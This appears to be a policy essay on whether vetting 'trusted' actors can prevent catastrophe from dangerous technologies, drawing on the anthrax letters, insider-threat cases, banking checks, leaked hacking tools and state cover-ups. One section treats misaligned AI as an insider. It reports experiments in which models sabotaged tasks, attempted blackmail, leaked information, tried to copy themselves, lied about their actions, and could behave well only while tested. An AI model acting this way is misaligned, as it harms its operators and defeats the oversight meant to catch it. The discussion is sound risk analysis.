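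Even if the Department had the wrong man, an insider may still have been involved. The letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and was then shared among research laboratories, so the spores probably came from a laboratory trusted to hold them. That inference is also uncertain, because the reviewers learned of inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. They wanted a fuller investigation.

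If the Department was right, Ivins was a false negative. A court-ordered panel of psychiatrists and other experts later traced how the Army had missed him. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had a long psychiatric history when the laboratory hired him in 1980. He left it off his annual medical forms, but on other forms he named a psychiatrist he had seen, and he signed waivers giving access to his records. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her notes. The panel believed that his history would have kept him from holding a security clearance and therefore from having access to anthrax. The Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

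Clues like these are much easier to interpret once there is a suspect. None of the panel's members believed a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A rule that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history would reject many harmless scientists and give others a reason to avoid treatment or hide it. Thorough investigators would have learned far more about Ivins, but they would still have had to decide how many people with similar records to turn away.

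Ivins also passed a polygraph in 2002. When investigators later learned that he had been taking psychotropic drugs at the time, they sent the charts to two more examiners, who both reported "classic" signs that he had used techniques for beating the test. The examiners may be right, although the 2003 polygraph review had warned that polygraphs appear more accurate than they are when examiners already know the evidence in a case. The FBI had also been relying on his laboratory for help. In March 2002 Ivins attended a meeting of researchers who were assisting the investigation, where his supervisor described what she was seeing in the letter spores.

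The investigation also produced a false positive. By August 2002 the public knew that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory until 1999. He had had access to the Ames strain, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. All of this had innocent explanations. Biodefence experts often devised such attacks for training exercises, for example, and Hatfill had a persistent infection. Investigators finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask.

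The investigators spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, considered over 1,000 people, and had physical evidence of the crime. People who vet applicants have much less time for each one and must judge them before there is any crime to investigate.

### What insider cases add

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes failures to stop insiders at nuclear plants, armies, banks and intelligence agencies. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This shows that insiders remain a danger even when a regime shuts strangers out. It doesn't show that a typical employee is more dangerous than a typical stranger, because fences and guards may partly explain why outsiders alone committed none of these thefts.

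In several of their cases, background checks failed in ways that a better questionnaire would not have prevented. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to help them take £26 million. The bank had designed its vault so that a dishonest manager could not open it alone, but this did not protect it when both managers were coerced.

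Colleagues often notice trouble that a background check misses. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. Beforehand, 97 per cent of them had worried a supervisor or co-worker, and their employers had ignored the signs. But to estimate how likely a worrying employee is to become a saboteur, we would also need to know how many employees worry a colleague and never sabotage anything. In most workplaces there must be many of them.

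Colleagues sometimes fail to report even clear warning signs. Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had earlier worked at five American nuclear power plants. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. People may keep quiet out of loyalty, for fear of seeming prejudiced, or to avoid the trouble that a report brings. US Army officers used the phrase "packaged for export" to describe giving a poor performer a good review so that another command would take him.

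Skilled insiders also monitor whether they are under suspicion. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working in the FBI's counterintelligence division, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. He also avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because the safeguards failed, so the cases can't show how often vetting succeeds. Such a collection would leave out spies who never applied or were turned down.

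### Labels that go out of date

Someone who was safe when vetted can also become dangerous later. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, and her favourite. In June 1984 she sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she did not want to look sectarian. In October Singh and another Sikh guard assassinated her. Earlier vetting could not have revealed how he would react to an order she had not yet given.

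Even perfect checks can leave dangerous people in an approved group, because people can change between checks. Suppose a regime approves 1,000 safe people, one of them turns dangerous each year, and everyone is checked again every five years. Someone who turns dangerous will stay in post for an average of 2.5 years before the next check, so the group will contain an average of 2.5 dangerous people. Annual checks would reduce that number to 0.5.

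Organisations can change even more completely than people, because a company can keep its name and approval after everyone in it has been replaced. A new owner or a shortage of money can change how it uses its access, and a new chief executive may cut the security team. The people and incentives assessed for the original approval may no longer be there. A regime can require approved organisations to report such changes, but it then relies on them to disclose that they have become less trustworthy.

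Incentives can distort the later checks too. Bunn and Sagan describe Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Its guards earned "outstanding" scores in mock attacks and $2.2 million in bonuses until inspectors found that managers had been telling them in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

### People who seek power

The base rate of dangerous actors may be higher in the positions where vetting mistakes would do the most harm. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in a 2020 essay, *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic people are especially dangerous because they may want power more than others do and may be more ruthless in pursuing it. They wrote that dictators with such traits had been involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. If they are right, competition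 to lead powerful organisations may select for the people vetting most needs to keep out.

If one candidate in 100 were dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, screening 10,000 people with the sensitive polygraph setting would clear 20 dangerous candidates instead of two. Dangerous candidates would also be unusually good at passing, since charm and a willingness to lie help in interviews. Althaus and Baumann therefore wanted researchers to develop measures of malevolence that people cannot manipulate, for use on heads of government and company executives.

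The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Judging a dead dictator's personality from biographies is unreliable. A list of tyrants also leaves out both the ruthless people who never rose and the decent ones who did, so nobody can use it to calculate a base rate for the heads of technology companies. But even a modest tendency for ruthless people to rise would matter, because a leader can do more damage than a clerk and is harder to check. Leaders can appoint the people who monitor them and can also overrule them, as Gandhi overruled her own officials with no ill intent.

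### What customer checks do in banking

Banks vet customers on a far larger scale than any laboratory vets scientists. Laws against money laundering also require them to watch for suspicious activity and report it. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that these measures together reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying sums: authorities intercept about $3 billion of the estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, about a hundred times the amount intercepted.

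That figure is not conclusive. Pol himself wrote that the data were poorly validated and that his findings could not be definitive. His earlier work, summarised in raytodd.blog's *Research claiming that AML rules are almost completely ineffective* (2018), used countries' own data and found interception rates from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent, a 33-fold range. That work also granted that the controls have a significant effect on the criminals they do identify, because police who trace the money make arrests and seize assets.

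The more serious objection is that money intercepted is a poor measure of crime prevented. If a fraudster gives up because no bank will open an account, there is nothing to seize, so the success isn't counted. Pol answers that the people who built the system never set measurable targets for reducing crime, so they can't show that it deters anyone. Both points seem right. The figures show that customer checks catch very little criminal money, but we can't tell from them how much crime the checks discourage.

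Banking also tests vetting combined with monitoring, because banks keep watching accounts after opening them. It may be an unusually hard test, since criminals can choose among thousands of banks or use cash. A technology with only a few suppliers offers fewer ways around the checks, though that advantage would be lost if many more suppliers appeared.

### Vetting as one layer

Few defenders of vetting claim that it catches everyone, but they can argue that it only has to make an attack harder. An attacker who must forge an identity, set up a plausible company or wait years for promotion may give up or make a mistake. With vetting, those monitoring the system also know whose behaviour they are watching, and they can revoke access in response to what they see.

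The polygraph review supports part of this reply. The National Research Council thought that testing probably has some value in deterring spies, prompting confessions and discouraging bad risks from applying. This value comes from people's belief that the test works, whether or not it does. But the Council warned that officials who also believe in the test might relax their other precautions.

Making access harder deters an opportunist more than it deters a foreign intelligence service. It may also push attackers towards bribery and blackmail, as Reynolds expected, and getting in is then only as hard as finding and compromising the approved person who is easiest to bribe or blackmail.

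Revoking access works well when misuse is gradual and visible, as theft and fraud often are, but badly when the first serious misuse is itself the catastrophe. The Army withdrew Ivins's access to the Ames strain in November 2007, six years after the anthrax letters.

The polygraph example gives a rough idea of how much vetting can contribute. Suppose that every approved spy eventually attempts a catastrophe, and that society wants to keep the chance of any attempt succeeding below 1 per cent. If vetting lets eight spies through, the other safeguards must have about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. If it lets two through, they need a 99.5 per cent chance. Better vetting is a real gain because it allows the other safeguards to fail four times as often, but they must still be highly reliable.

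## Can trusted actors cause catastrophe without malice?

Even if vetting kept everyone who meant harm from getting access to a dangerous technology, the people with access could still misjudge what it would do, lose it to a thief, or build an AI system that acts against their instructions. Checking their intentions would not reveal these dangers.

### Honest mistakes among many actors

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied, became the country's most hated pest, and destroyed large areas of farmland.

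*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a problem that arises when each of several people can take a step that affects everybody. If each decides alone, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic of them therefore decides for everybody, even if they all care only about the common good.

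Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of N well-meaning actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. Each then judges correctly with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, they all judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each misjudge independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one misjudges is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent. For the chance to be only 10 per cent with ten actors, each would have to misjudge only about 1 per cent of the time.

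p is smaller when the step is more harmful. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, so an actor needs a larger error to mistake a disaster for a benefit than to mistake a mildly harmful step for one. If the harm is about as large as a typical error, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of four actors will misjudge the step as good.

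This means that every additional loyal actor adds to the danger, whereas loyal employees in the polygraph example added nothing. This applies only to steps that one actor can impose on everybody, such as publishing a model that nobody can recall. A water utility that scans its own software mostly risks its own systems, so a regime can admit many such users. Vetting would also help if it tested people's judgement, but the AI companies' access programmes mainly check identity, record and purpose.

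The 65 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they probably share some mistakes. If all ten relied on a single analysis, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would fall to 10 per cent. If they formed two groups of five, each with its own analysis, it would be 19 per cent.

Shared errors also weaken the obvious remedy of letting the majority decide. If ten actors err independently, six or more will be wrong in about one decision in 6,800, but if they all rely on the same analysis, the majority will be wrong in one decision in ten. Commercial pressure could also raise p by pushing everyone's estimate in the same direction. At p = 0.2, with errors otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead is 89 per cent.

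Bostrom and colleagues want actors in this position to be more cautious than their own judgement suggests. The actors can pool their information, hold a vote or defer to an existing law. An actor that can't contact the others can reason that, if nobody else is willing to go ahead, its own estimate of the benefit is probably the highest and therefore probably too high. It should act only if the benefit looks large enough to allow for that error. In one version of the model, this margin nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four.

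*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because rational agents who know they are fallible will act conservatively. That seems right, but acting this way would be hard for a company. It would have to estimate how many rivals could take the same step, which is difficult if they keep their projects secret, and then give up a benefit that it sincerely believes in.

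Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is not clear whether more conformity would have improved history. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. But even if most past rebels did good, that would be weak reassurance about a technology where a single mistake could be irreversible.

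### Capabilities that leak

In early 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Most accounts trace the tool to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack* noted that the NSA had not confirmed this. But when reporters asked about the leak that December, the White House adviser Tom Bossert said the government "needs to better protect its tools", according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*.

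On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread automatically between vulnerable machines. In the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), Bossert blamed North Korea and said the attack had disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. He put the cost in the billions, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

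The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. The attack did not specifically target the NHS. It locked staff at 34 trusts out of their devices, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, though its organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. The damage might have been much worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the program that evening, which stopped it from locking more devices.

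In June 2017, Russia's military released NotPetya, according to the American and British governments. The program made data on infected machines useless. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) reported that it reached about 200,000 computers through a Microsoft flaw that a leak of NSA tools had made public. The shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million to recover. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

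The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. It put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One, a Pennsylvania health system, lost access to critical computers for about a week. The charges are accusations rather than findings by a court.

The NSA did not attack any hospitals, and the victims could have protected themselves better. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Still, a regime that sorts actors would have trusted the NSA and distrusted North Korea, whose hackers got the tool anyway. Knowing that the NSA meant no harm to British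 hospitals would not have helped anyone predict this, and it would have been more useful to know how well the agency could guard an easily copied file.

Microsoft president Brad Smith compared the theft to somebody stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*. The comparison understates the problem, because a thief can fire a missile only once, while both attacks, less than seven weeks apart, relied on the leaked material.

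Smith wanted intelligence agencies to tell software companies about such flaws instead of hoarding them. According to eWeek, Bossert said the government withholds, for national security purposes, about 10 per cent of the flaws it finds. The agencies may have good reasons for withholding each one, but as long as they do, the software company is less likely to fix it. If the flaw leaks, attackers may get it before most users have installed a fix.

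The formula for honest mistakes also applies to leaks. If 50 organisations hold copies of a dangerous tool, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40 per cent. Structured access reduces this risk because only the developer keeps a copy, but a thief who took that copy could remove the restrictions.

### AI systems with inside access

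An AI model that works inside a company may be able to read its code, run programs on its computers and handle its customers' data. The model is trusted in the engineer's sense, because its failure could defeat the company's safeguards. Yet it is neither an outsider nor a responsible developer, since the company has given it access, but it has no record as a citizen or employee to vet and nobody can sue it for breaking a contract. Its developers may be honest and careful and still find that it does something they never wanted, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

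In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose treating such models as insiders. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and at the AI Policy Network. They start from an American government definition, under which an insider is a threat if they might use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This covers careless employees as well as spies, so it can also cover a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended, without anyone having to decide whether a machine can be malicious.

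Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models already run on the US military's classified networks, and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, tried to blackmail people, passed information to outsiders and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Some have also lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does these things in an artificial test may not do them in ordinary use.

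Most of the remedies that Pistillo and colleagues propose come from programmes for human staff. Governments judge employees against common guidelines before giving them access to secrets. Officials would similarly test a model in the conditions where it will work, with testers actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Governments also keep vetting employees after hiring them and monitor what they do on classified networks. The equivalent for a model is continuous monitoring, with rules that set out which behaviour will lead to loss of access. Existing programmes may not apply to models, because most define an insider as a person.

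The most useful idea they borrow is that approval has to be renewed. They want officials to keep checking a model's reliability for as long as it is in use, not just at purchase. They also want controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both tests and monitoring, much like a bank's controls on its clerks.

But they go too far in calling the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". Much of what restrains a human insider is the prospect of losing a job or going to prison, and there is no good reason to think these threats work on a model. Programmes for human insiders also try to help employees who seem likely to do damage, for instance because of debts or a grievance. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

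A bigger difference is that all copies of a model share the same flaws, whereas an agency might have only one disloyal analyst among a thousand. This undermines the banks' two-person rule, which works because two clerks are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. If two copies of one model check each other, they may make the same mistake or fall for the same trick.

In other ways models are easier to control than people. A tester can put the same model through thousands of situations, reset it after each one and record everything it does, which no employer could do with an employee. A developer can also retrain a faulty model or withdraw it everywhere at once. These advantages shrink if the model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Investigators of human insiders can also draw on decades of real cases, whereas most of the evidence that Pistillo and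 colleagues cite about models comes from experiments.

### Classifying risks by responsibility and intent

A threat model can track responsibility without dividing everyone into two groups. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use five yes-or-no questions to classify the ways AI could harm a whole society. They ask whether one group is mainly accountable for creating the technology, whether that group expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers place every case in one of six types.

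| Type | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for the technology | Trading programs from many firms interact and briefly wipe $1 trillion off the US stock market, as happened in 2010 |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expect no major impact on society | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the text leaks |
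| Worse than expected | The creators expect a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust each other |
| Willful indifference | The creators expect a substantial risk but do not intend harm | A company ignores staff who warn that a profitable product is hurting its users |
| Criminal weaponization | The creators intend harm and do not act for a state | Somebody adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
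| State weaponization | The creators intend harm and act for a state | An army uses armed drones for mass killing |

Only criminal weaponization closely matches the malicious outsider. A state that turns AI into a weapon also intends harm, but a sorting regime may well have classed that state as trusted. In the other four types, nobody intends harm. The types may differ greatly in how often they occur and how much damage they do, so we can't conclude from this count that two thirds of the danger is unintended.

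*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in the literature, has the same limitation. It records how writers describe risks, not how much harm has occurred. Its sources consistently present misuse as something people do on purpose, which is more or less true by definition, and generally present discrimination and false information as things AI systems cause unintentionally.

The classification is more useful for choosing remedies. When many firms' systems interact badly, each firm may be behaving reasonably, so somebody has to monitor the interactions. Critch and Russell suggest audits for indifferent companies and technical barriers to stop criminals from tampering with software. The same company can also fall under different types for different products, whereas a trusted label covers everything it does.

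"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" classifies risks mostly through questions about a technology's creators, so it is hard to apply when one party makes a tool and another misuses it. EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, shows the difficulty, although it was not an AI system. The agency probably built it to use against foreign targets, which fits the category of state weaponization. But the harm to hospitals came after the tool leaked and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which is more like a laboratory leak.

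Critch and Russell mention that leading scientists and AI executives signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. A developer that expects a substantial risk but does not intend harm falls under their category of willful indifference, even if it is working hard to make its models safe. The label is unfair to such a developer, but it makes clear, as the word "responsible" does not, that a company can foresee a grave danger, mean no harm and go ahead anyway.

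### Why malice still matters

Malice is still a special danger because an attacker looks for the worst outcome. Suppose a system can fail in 1,000 equally likely ways, one of them catastrophic. A random fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic, but an attacker who has studied the system can choose that failure every time. Attacks could therefore do more harm overall even if they were much rarer. If accidents were 100 times as common but each attack did 1,000 times as much damage, attacks would do ten times as much harm in total.

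An attacker can also make safeguards fail together. If two safeguards each fail on one day in 100, independently of each other, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. An attacker who can disable one only has to wait for the other to fail, which takes about 100 days on average.

Experts who worry about accidents take attackers seriously too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competition between developers. The last two do not require anyone to be malicious.

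Real attackers often fall short of the worst outcome. WannaCry's makers left a kill switch in the program. The program also did not unlock the computers of victims who paid, so the payments soon stopped. But designers of safeguards have to plan for careful attackers, who would avoid such mistakes.

They also have to allow for an AI system that searches in the same way without wanting to hurt anybody. If a safeguard keeps the system from reaching its goal, the system may try one way around it after another until something works, using the access its developer gave it.

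## What have governments and militaries concealed?

States are a good test of whether trusted parties report their own accidents and breaches honestly. Their archives eventually open, governments fall and former officials talk, so historians can sometimes compare what a state told others with what it knew at the time.

A state may keep a secret to protect a military advantage, to spare officials blame, or to get away with breaking a promise. An inspection regime can accommodate military secrets by letting a few cleared inspectors see what the public can't. The other motives are harder to accommodate, because an official who fears blame or is breaking the rules wants to keep the inspectors out too.

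### Weapons programmes in treaty states

In 1974, Soviet officials set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency for developing biological weapons. It came to employ at least 30,000 people. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records.

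In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet medical journals blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 two physicians who had dealt with the outbreak repeated this account in the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. American scientists who questioned them thought the explanation was plausible but incomplete.

The story was persuasive because most of it was true. The number of deaths was about right. Sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax, and officials had burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. Only the cause was false, and it isn't clear which of the people repeating the story knew that.

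Four of the scientists who had heard the physicians later helped write the study that refuted them, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The team worked without the hospital records, which local doctors said the KGB had confiscated. They used a list of the dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, along with gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip running four kilometres from a military laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city.

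Five patients who neither lived nor usually worked in that area had attended army reserve classes there, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and his co-authors concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

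The silence may have led to avoidable deaths. Doctors did not identify anthrax until 11 April, and at least 14 people had died before then, according to the dates in the study's case list. If the laboratory's staff knew about the leak, a prompt warning from them could have led to earlier treatment. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives an account in which workers removed a clogged filter, did not replace it and ran the machines for several hours. If that account is right, somebody should have noticed quite soon, but Meselson and colleagues did not establish what caused the release.

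Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press in 1980, and in 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the weapons programme. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work caused the epidemic. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Even after this report, the head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted the explanation. The accident was officially hidden for 13 years, and the motives for hiding it are hard to separate. A government might admit to an ordinary laboratory accident, but admitting to this one would have exposed a breach of the treaty.

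Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this treaty had inspectors, but Iraq deceived them. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and declared the reactors and fuel at its main research centre, Tuwaitha. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly and found nothing missing. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment, which concentrates the form of uranium that a bomb needs, at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. They also used an inspected reactor to make a few grams of plutonium from material they had not declared. Because the inspectors checked what Iraq had declared, they could account for all of it correctly and still miss a weapons programme.

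Iraq's secret nuclear programme ran for about ten years before the 1991 Gulf War led to its exposure. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and an Iraqi defector described enrichment equipment that Western analysts had not expected. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Some governments had never trusted Iraq, and Israel had bombed one of its reactors in 1981, but Iraq was in good standing by the inspection system's standards. As late as 1990, the IAEA's head of safeguards had called its cooperation exemplary.

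The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* described South Korea as complying with IAEA safeguards "often in exemplary fashion". But in 2002 and 2003 South Korea twice refused to let the agency visit a laser laboratory, and it maintained that the laboratory's enrichment research used no nuclear material. In August 2004 it admitted that scientists there had enriched uranium in 2000. They had made only 0.2 grams, far less than a bomb needs. The uranium averaged about 10 per cent uranium-235, but some of it reached 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also lists undeclared work from the 1980s, including the production of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal.

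In one case South Korea sent the agency a false record. In April and May 1982, scientists in Seoul studied how to separate plutonium by dissolving a small bundle of fuel that they had irradiated in a research reactor. An inventory dated 31 May listed the bundle as still in the reactor. The following year South Korea reported that it had discarded the bundle without irradiating it.

The IAEA found the first sign of this experiment in November 1997, when samples from the site contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The technique was new, so the agency treated the result with caution. South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when the agency raised it in 1999. It did so in March 2004, 22 years after the experiment, when more samples had confirmed the finding. The enrichment work came out that summer because South Korea had just ratified an agreement that required it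 to declare more of its nuclear activities, as the Arms Control Association noted.

How much of this was concealment by the state depends on who knew. The government said its scientists had acted without its knowledge and only the head of their institute had authorised the laser work. According to the Nautilus Institute, the head and his staff did not tell the ministry until June 2004, and they seem to have thought they could hide such a small amount. If so, the ministry had been passing on false assurances in good faith. The agency could not fully check the older work because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories.

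The agency's board called the failure to report a "serious concern" but noted the small quantities and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complained that Iran had received far harsher treatment for much the same violations. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a South Korean weapons programme.

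### Accidents and experiments that embarrassed officials

On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, that made plutonium for British weapons. It burned for 16 hours. The government couldn't hide the fire, because it had to ban milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. In November it published a summary of the official inquiry, which was carried out by a committee under the physicist William Penney. *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale* confirms that the summary gave the cause as overheated fuel. But the government withheld the full report for 30 years.

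Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing the report on the Windscale nuclear accident would not be in the public interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*. Officials then tried hard to recover every copy. Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, and the editor of a radiation-protection journal said Macmillan feared that the failings described in the report would put this at risk (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). A news broadcast described in Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) gave another motive, fear of damaging public confidence in the nuclear industry.

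Neither motive had much to do with keeping secrets from an enemy. Macmillan did not keep the findings from all Americans, since members of a US atomic energy team received information from the inquiry. He may have worried more about opinion in Washington than about what American engineers knew. Some foreign officials knew more about the accident than the British public did.

How much the government concealed is disputed. When the papers came out in January 1988, an energy minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that they contained nothing new about the fire's causes or effects (Hansard, 1988). If he was right, the government had mainly hidden the inquiry's account of who had failed and how. People living near a reactor have good reason to want that account, since it helps them judge whether the same organisation should run the next one.

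Within two weeks of the fire at Windscale, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet weapons site in the Urals, and the authorities evacuated 10,000 people. The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. British officials could hide much less about Windscale, but they kept those details secret for almost as long.

American officials also hid information to avoid embarrassment. In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed a group of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, to investigate how government agencies had used radiation on people. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* reports nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers, much as researchers do today, and probably harmed nobody. But doctors also injected plutonium into hospital patients who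 had no prospect of benefiting from it. At least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after the government failed to require ventilation in the mines or to warn the miners adequately.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme in 1947, said publicly that it would limit secrecy to what national security required. Its internal papers show other reasons. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 memo telling staff not to release any document about human experiments that might turn public opinion or "result in legal suits". A Commission reviewer warned that a report on the plutonium injections could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". The Commission kept the report secret, although an earlier reviewer had recommended releasing it. A fuller report, on which many plutonium safety procedures relied, was not public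 until 1971.

A new ethical rule made the secrecy worse. In 1947 the Commission began to require that patients give informed consent and have some prospect of benefit, and it then applied the same conditions when deciding which past experiments to declassify. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, explains that all 17 plutonium injections doctors had given before the rule failed these conditions, so they had to stay secret. Anyone who judged the Commission by its declassified experiments would have concluded that it followed its own rules.

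The secrecy around human radiation experiments was never total. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* found that after about 1950 officials very rarely classified the existence of an experiment, and that one division of the Atomic Energy Commission advertised its successes with human subjects. Yet the Commission at times denied that it experimented on humans at all. A newsletter drew attention to the experiments in 1976, and *Mother Jones* magazine did so again in 1981, after a reporter used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain hundreds of documents. The Advisory Committee, which President Clinton had appointed, reported in 1995, half a century after the first plutonium injections.

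### A cipher company with secret owners

More than 120 countries bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German intelligence service secretly owned the company in equal shares from June 1970. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994, according to the Crypto Museum, and sold off the company's assets in 2018.

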